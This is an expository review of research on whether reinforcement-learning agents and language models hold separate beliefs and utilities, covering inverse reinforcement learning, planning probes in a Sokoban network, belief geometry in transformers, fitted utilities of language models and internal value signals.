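Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer rewards from behaviour when the observer knows the transition probabilities. Behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ assigns any fixed number to each state, also leaves it unchanged, because in an endless task this changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount.

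A single choice leaves a wide range of possible values for an unknown utility, even when other utilities are known. If the walker takes her umbrella at a 0.3 chance of rain, and her two comfortable strolls are worth 10 and 8, a wet stroll could be worth anything below 3.3. If she also takes it at 0.21 but leaves it at 0.19, the wet stroll must be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues cite a similar result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, that an observer can fully determine a reward only by knowing the best policy in several environments.

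People may make inferences like these about themselves. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) starts from the finding that people often act first and then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. They may then adopt these as their own. Cushman proposes that this is useful because habits, instincts and social norms contain useful information that isn't in the form of beliefs and desires, and rationalising an action can convert some of it into a form the person can reason with.

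Suppose the walker takes her umbrella every grey morning out of habit, and has never considered how often it rains. If she knows that a dry stroll without the umbrella is worth 10 to her, a stroll with it 8, and a wet stroll 0, and she trusts the habit, she can infer that the chance of rain is at least 0.2. She could then use this to decide whether to hang out her washing, which the stored habit couldn't help with. But if she wrongly thinks a wet stroll is worth 5, she will infer a chance of at least 0.4, although the true figure may be 0.3. Because many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same habit, she can only get a useful answer if she is already roughly right about one of them.

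Cushman calls rationalisation a fiction because it attributes an action to reasoning that never took place, and useful because he thinks it improves later decisions. Experiments showing that people rationalise are not enough to show that benefit. If he is right, a person may have separate beliefs and desires after a choice that she made without them. Her sincere explanation of why she took the umbrella would then be poor evidence of how she chose, even if she uses those beliefs and desires to make her next decision.

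## What do trained neural networks represent?

"Model-free" describes the training method and leaves open what the trained network contains. A model-free algorithm adjusts a network's weights so that it predicts reward better or earns more of it, and the network can develop any internal organisation that helps. The networks that Hennig and colleagues trained only to predict reward developed something like beliefs, and Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent's choices reveal a model of its world. Researchers therefore have to study a trained network's activity and choices to find out whether it keeps probabilities and utilities separate.

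### A plan for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from 250 million steps of model-free training. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move.

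The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take weighted sums of a network's activity. One probe used the network's 32 numbers for a square to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the board's layout, so the network itself had computed most of what the predictions required. Across the whole board, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing.

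To test whether the agent used this decodable plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route were decoded as "never" and the start of the long route as the next direction to take. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these alterations and after alterations of similar size in random directions.

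| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Same, random alteration | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Same, random alteration | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The decoded plan also matched the agent's eventual behavior more closely when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers. Among versions of the network saved during training, those with more accurate decoded plans tended to solve more additional levels when given extra time. Extra time would not help a table of Q-values, because looking up the same entry again gives the same answer.

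In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a similar network builds its plans. They could read the plan from what they call path channels without training a probe. A channel has one number for each square, and a path channel for "right" is active wherever a box or the agent will later move right. Erasing what 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

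The connections between these channels extend a plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the path and deletes the last few steps, which lets another path grow. The connections encode how each move changes a position, so they contain part of a transition model, although the training algorithm never used one. Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening these connections by a factor of 1.4.

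Both studies are good evidence that networks trained without a model can use predictions of future moves, but neither shows that the networks use probabilities. Sokoban is deterministic, so a legal push always moves the box, and a planner never has to weigh one possible result against another. A probe may give a 70 per cent chance that the agent will push a box right, but that figure measures the observer's uncertainty about the agent's plan. To look for probabilities, researchers would need a game in which pushes sometimes fail, so that the agent has to choose between a short, risky route and a long, safe one. They could look for separate utilities by making some targets worth more than others and then changing those values without further training.

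### Values that contain information about the world

A less direct approach is to study only a network's value predictions. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this with an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation to play Crafter, a survival game. The paper changes only one thing in a scene at a time and records how the predicted return changes. It concludes that after long training the value function forms an implicit model of the game.

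Such changes show that the network has learned what matters for future reward, but a network can respond this way without a separate model. In the earlier hall example, moving the learner from the empty room to the lever room would raise its predicted return from 0 to 3, even though it stored no probabilities.

An observer who has an agent's values for many different rewards can recover a model, as in the example with dry and wet days. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) presents a learning algorithm that does this by inferring the transition probabilities from the agent's Q-values. One agent had learned only to move a simulated arm to chosen positions. The model recovered from its Q-values was good enough to train new policies that controlled the arm's velocity almost optimally. The probabilities could therefore be decoded from the agent's values, but the new policies used them, rather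 than the agent itself.

### Beliefs in networks that only predict

Most language models are transformers, and they first learn to predict the next token of a text. This training involves no rewards, but it can still lead a network to form beliefs. If a hidden state determines which tokens are likely, a good predictor should track the probability of each hidden state.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this idea on sequences from artificial processes with known hidden states. If a process has three hidden states, an ideal observer would use Bayes' rule to update three probabilities after every token. Because these add up to 1, each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner and equal probabilities in the middle. For one such process, called Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form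 a fractal.

The researchers then examined the transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They found a linear projection of this activity that closely reproduced the fractal, and closer matches were associated with better predictions. A belief state can contain more information than predicting the next token requires. For example, two hidden states might be equally likely to produce an "a" next but lead to different tokens later.

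Later work has examined how transformers form these beliefs and whether they use them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes the shapes to a constrained form of belief updating by attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to sequences produced by interacting agents. It proves that if certain parts of the process start out uncorrelated, the ideal belief about the whole is always the product of separate beliefs about the parts. With two parts that have three and four hidden states, a predictor can keep 3 + 4 = 7 probabilities instead of 3 × 4 = 12.

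*Beliefs in feedback* reports that trained transformers represent the separate beliefs linearly and rely on them causally. The causal evidence matters because Hennig and colleagues could decode beliefs even from networks with random connections, so decoding a belief doesn't show that a network uses it. But these transformers use their beliefs only to predict tokens and have no preferences among them, so the experiments can't show whether a network would combine its beliefs with utilities.

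### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

The best-known study of utilities in language models is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

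They then fitted a utility function to these frequencies. In their Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance that a language model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If a kayak has a mean utility of 0.6 and a horse has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the kayak Φ(0.6) = 73 per cent of the time.

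The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, and in the largest the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 per cent. These results show that a utility function can describe their choices between outcomes that are certain, but they are not evidence about probabilities.

The researchers next asked the models to compare lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1.2 for $100 and −0.6 for $0. The lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.3. If the lottery's own fitted utility, based on the model's comparisons of it with other outcomes, is 0.5, the error is 0.2. The average error was smaller for larger models.

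Mazeika and colleagues' way of measuring utility didn't guarantee this result. They inferred the distances between utilities from how consistently a model chose one outcome over another, and a model could choose consistently between outcomes that were certain without valuing lotteries at their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would have guaranteed the result, because it uses lotteries to set those distances.

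They found a similar trend for lotteries with unstated probabilities. For example, larger models valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election at close to the average utility of the individual Democrats who might win, weighted by their chances. A model could arrive at this value by combining its beliefs with its utilities. But it might instead have learned separate evaluations of the party and its politicians from its training texts. These would tend to agree because the texts did, even if the model never calculated one from the other.

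A further test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final ones. Suppose the final situations have utilities of 1 and 0. If one start leads to the better ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, the starts should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models had utilities that fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the method doesn't fit any set of probabilities it is given.

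All of these results concern describability. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's mean utility and variance from a model's activity as it read the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes explained choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices, so the utilities are decodable. To test whether models use these utilities, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers show that the preferences extend beyond choosing "A" or "B", but a model could name its favourite painting without multiplying anything by a probability.

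They also retrained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. If the model stored utilities separately, this training might have changed them without changing its beliefs. It could equally have changed evaluations that already combined beliefs and utilities. The increase in agreement is compatible with either explanation.

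### Are these preferences stable?

The forced choice between "A" and "B" may make a model's preferences look more definite than they are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a transformer always assigns probabilities to tokens, but nothing in its architecture makes those probabilities behave like stable preferences. The paper therefore treats the conditions for stable preferences as restrictions to test. For instance, two labels for the same option should be equally likely, and a model with complete preferences should assign no probability to tokens other than the offered labels.

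Averaging over the order of the options removes some of these problems but can hide others. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half of the time across both orders, so it will look indifferent between the outcomes even though its answer doesn't depend on them.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that single-question tests treat a model as one person with a fixed personality. It argues that a model trained on many people's writing is better understood as a population. On this view, a model's values form a probability distribution, and the values it expresses depend on the context and on how it reasons. This is consistent with the finding that one utility function can fit many answers to one kind of prompt, but the same function may not fit answers to other kinds.

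Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities influence the quality of a model's work. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had left out of the fit. Next, they asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if the work won a competition. Other language models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was tied to each text.

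| What the prompt changed | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The fitted utilities made no detectable difference, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. An appeal for effort did improve the models' work, so their performance was not already at its limit.

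One possible explanation is that the models assigned a low probability to the sponsor paying. If that probability is q, and extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.1, the effort raises a model's expected utility by only 0.1 × q times the difference in utility between winning and not winning. With q near 0, even a strong preference would provide almost no incentive. The results for harmful outcomes are some evidence against this explanation, because the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a harmful cause in the prompt might reduce quality without any calculation of expected utility. The experiment shows that utilities can describe a model's choices in one setting without guiding its behaviour in another, but it doesn't show that models have no utilities of any kind.

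### Do stated probabilities explain choices?

A language model can also report a probability in words. That report might reflect the belief behind its decisions, or it might be unconnected to them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test of this that doesn't require knowing the model's utilities. In one conversation, a model reads a patient's details and gives the probability of an illness. In another, it reads the same details and decides whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or make no diagnosis.

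If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the illness, then among patients given the same probability, those it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the rest. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It diagnoses 40, of whom 18 are ill, and only 12 of the other 60 are ill. The stated probability was accurate on average, but the diagnosed patients were more than twice as likely to be ill as the rest, so the model must have used information that the stated probability left out. Differences in utility can't explain this if the utilities depend only on the decision and the illness, because the same utilities then apply to all 100 patients.

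The researchers tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, and all 16 combinations of model and task failed. The failures were often small. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict the illness reduced the average error by about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama.

A second condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, a model should shift towards decisions that are better if the patient is ill. The evidence clearly supported this in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly contradicted it in one. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a stated probability changed when they told the model how they would score it. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, it varied about as much as when they repeated the original question. This stability is important because a belief represented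 separately from utilities should stay the same when only the stakes change.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, varied the stakes more systematically. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produces the higher result. The models had to give a probability in some form for three of the questions and make a decision for the other thirteen. Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict each model's answers about a case from a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

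This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions correctly ranked a model's answers to two cases about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Allowing two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the probability stated in answer to one question had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

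Some decisions were bets that gain r points if the event happens and lose 1 point otherwise. At probability p, a bet has an expected gain of r · p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). Someone with a belief of 0.15 should therefore respond like this:

| Gain if the event happens | Lowest probability worth betting on | Decision at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | Decline |
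| 9 | 10% | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | Accept |

Other prompts set the same thresholds by stating them directly or by giving the costs of the two kinds of error. Smolin and Wilder compare three models in detail. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of them, came closest to switching at the instructed thresholds, whichever way the prompt described them. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B switched at different points depending on the description, and weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. (Risk aversion could explain some of that caution.)

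This experiment comes closest, among the evidence from language models' choices, to what we would expect if models represented probabilities and utilities separately. The belief about a case stays the same while new payoffs change the decision, whereas a model that stored a value for each action would have to relearn those values. The result still shows only that the choices can be described in terms of separate beliefs and utilities, because a network might map the case and the payoffs to a decision without any internal state for the belief. The payoffs also came from the prompt, so the experiment tests whether a model can apply utilities it is given, not whether it has its own.

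Part of a model's belief may also be in the text it writes while reasoning. When Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from two of the models, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line the model had followed. A model that writes down a probability, multiplies it by a payoff and bases its answer on the result is using a separate probability and payoff, even if its activity doesn't separate them before it starts to write.

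Choices between simple gambles are less informative, although many models make them well. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure option:

| | Gamble has the higher expected value | Gamble has the lower expected value | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
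| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% |

Most of the models avoided the gamble when the expected values were equal, so they didn't always treat money as utility. But some of these equal-value choices were between a sure option and a gamble whose gain equaled its loss, which implies even odds. If every gamble had even odds, a model could choose well by averaging the two amounts, without using a probability that varied between gambles.

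### Value signals inside language models

Group-relative policy optimisation trains a language model without a value network, but the model's own activity may still predict reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used temporal-difference learning to train a probe to predict from a model's activity whether it would answer a question correctly, then discarded the probe's least important inputs. They found that less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer, which they call value neurons, could predict success about as well as the whole layer.

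To test whether the value neurons matter, they set the activity of the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across four layers. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6 per cent. In one layer, silencing value neurons also reduced accuracy on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on two factual recall tests.

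Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons overlap with some that have unusually large activity. Silencing those could damage a model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to value. There is also a problem in interpreting the signal, even if the neurons do what the researchers suggest. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so

value = P(correct) × 1 + P(wrong) × 0 = P(correct)

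If every correct answer earns the same reward, a neuron that encodes expected reward would behave identically to one that encodes the model's confidence. Researchers could tell them apart by increasing the reward for correct answers to some questions, which should raise the expected reward but not the confidence.

The same study reports "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts changes in the chance of success during an answer. The researchers estimated this chance after each paragraph by letting the model finish the answer many times. Without discounting, each change in this chance is a prediction error. In their examples, activity peaked when the model made unexpected progress and dropped when it made a logical mistake. But the model's weights don't change while it answers, so these signals can't train them the way dopamine is thought to train a brain.

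A language model can also learn within a single prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems as text. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many components with only a few active at once, and found components that closely matched temporal-difference errors. By intervening on these components, they showed that the model used them to compute both the errors and Q-values. So although the Sokoban networks contain part of a model despite being trained without one, a network trained only to predict text can do something like model-free learning.

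A signal can also be decodable but have no apparent effect on the choice. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether language models distinguish gains and losses that have already been paid out from those that exist only on paper, a distinction that can affect how much risk people take. It found a direction in a model's activity that tracked the difference. At first this direction also seemed to predict betting, since a one-standard-deviation increase went with a bet 84 Swiss francs larger. This fell to 5 francs, and was no longer statistically reliable, once the analysis controlled for differences between the prompts. Across matched pairs of prompts, changes in the signal had almost no correlation with changes in the bet (0.07).

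*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to games. It first tests whether a probe can decode which action has the higher payoff, then whether the model's choices follow the decoded signal even when that signal differs from the true payoffs. If they do, the signal is more likely to be part of how the model chooses than a by-product of reading the prompt.

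Even this wouldn't show that a network multiplies a probability by a utility. To test for multiplication, researchers could find one pattern of activity that represents the chance of winning and another that represents the prize, then alter only the first. If the network multiplies the two, the change should affect its values more when the prize is larger. Rouault and colleagues did not find this effect in the choices of people playing slot machines in their experiment.
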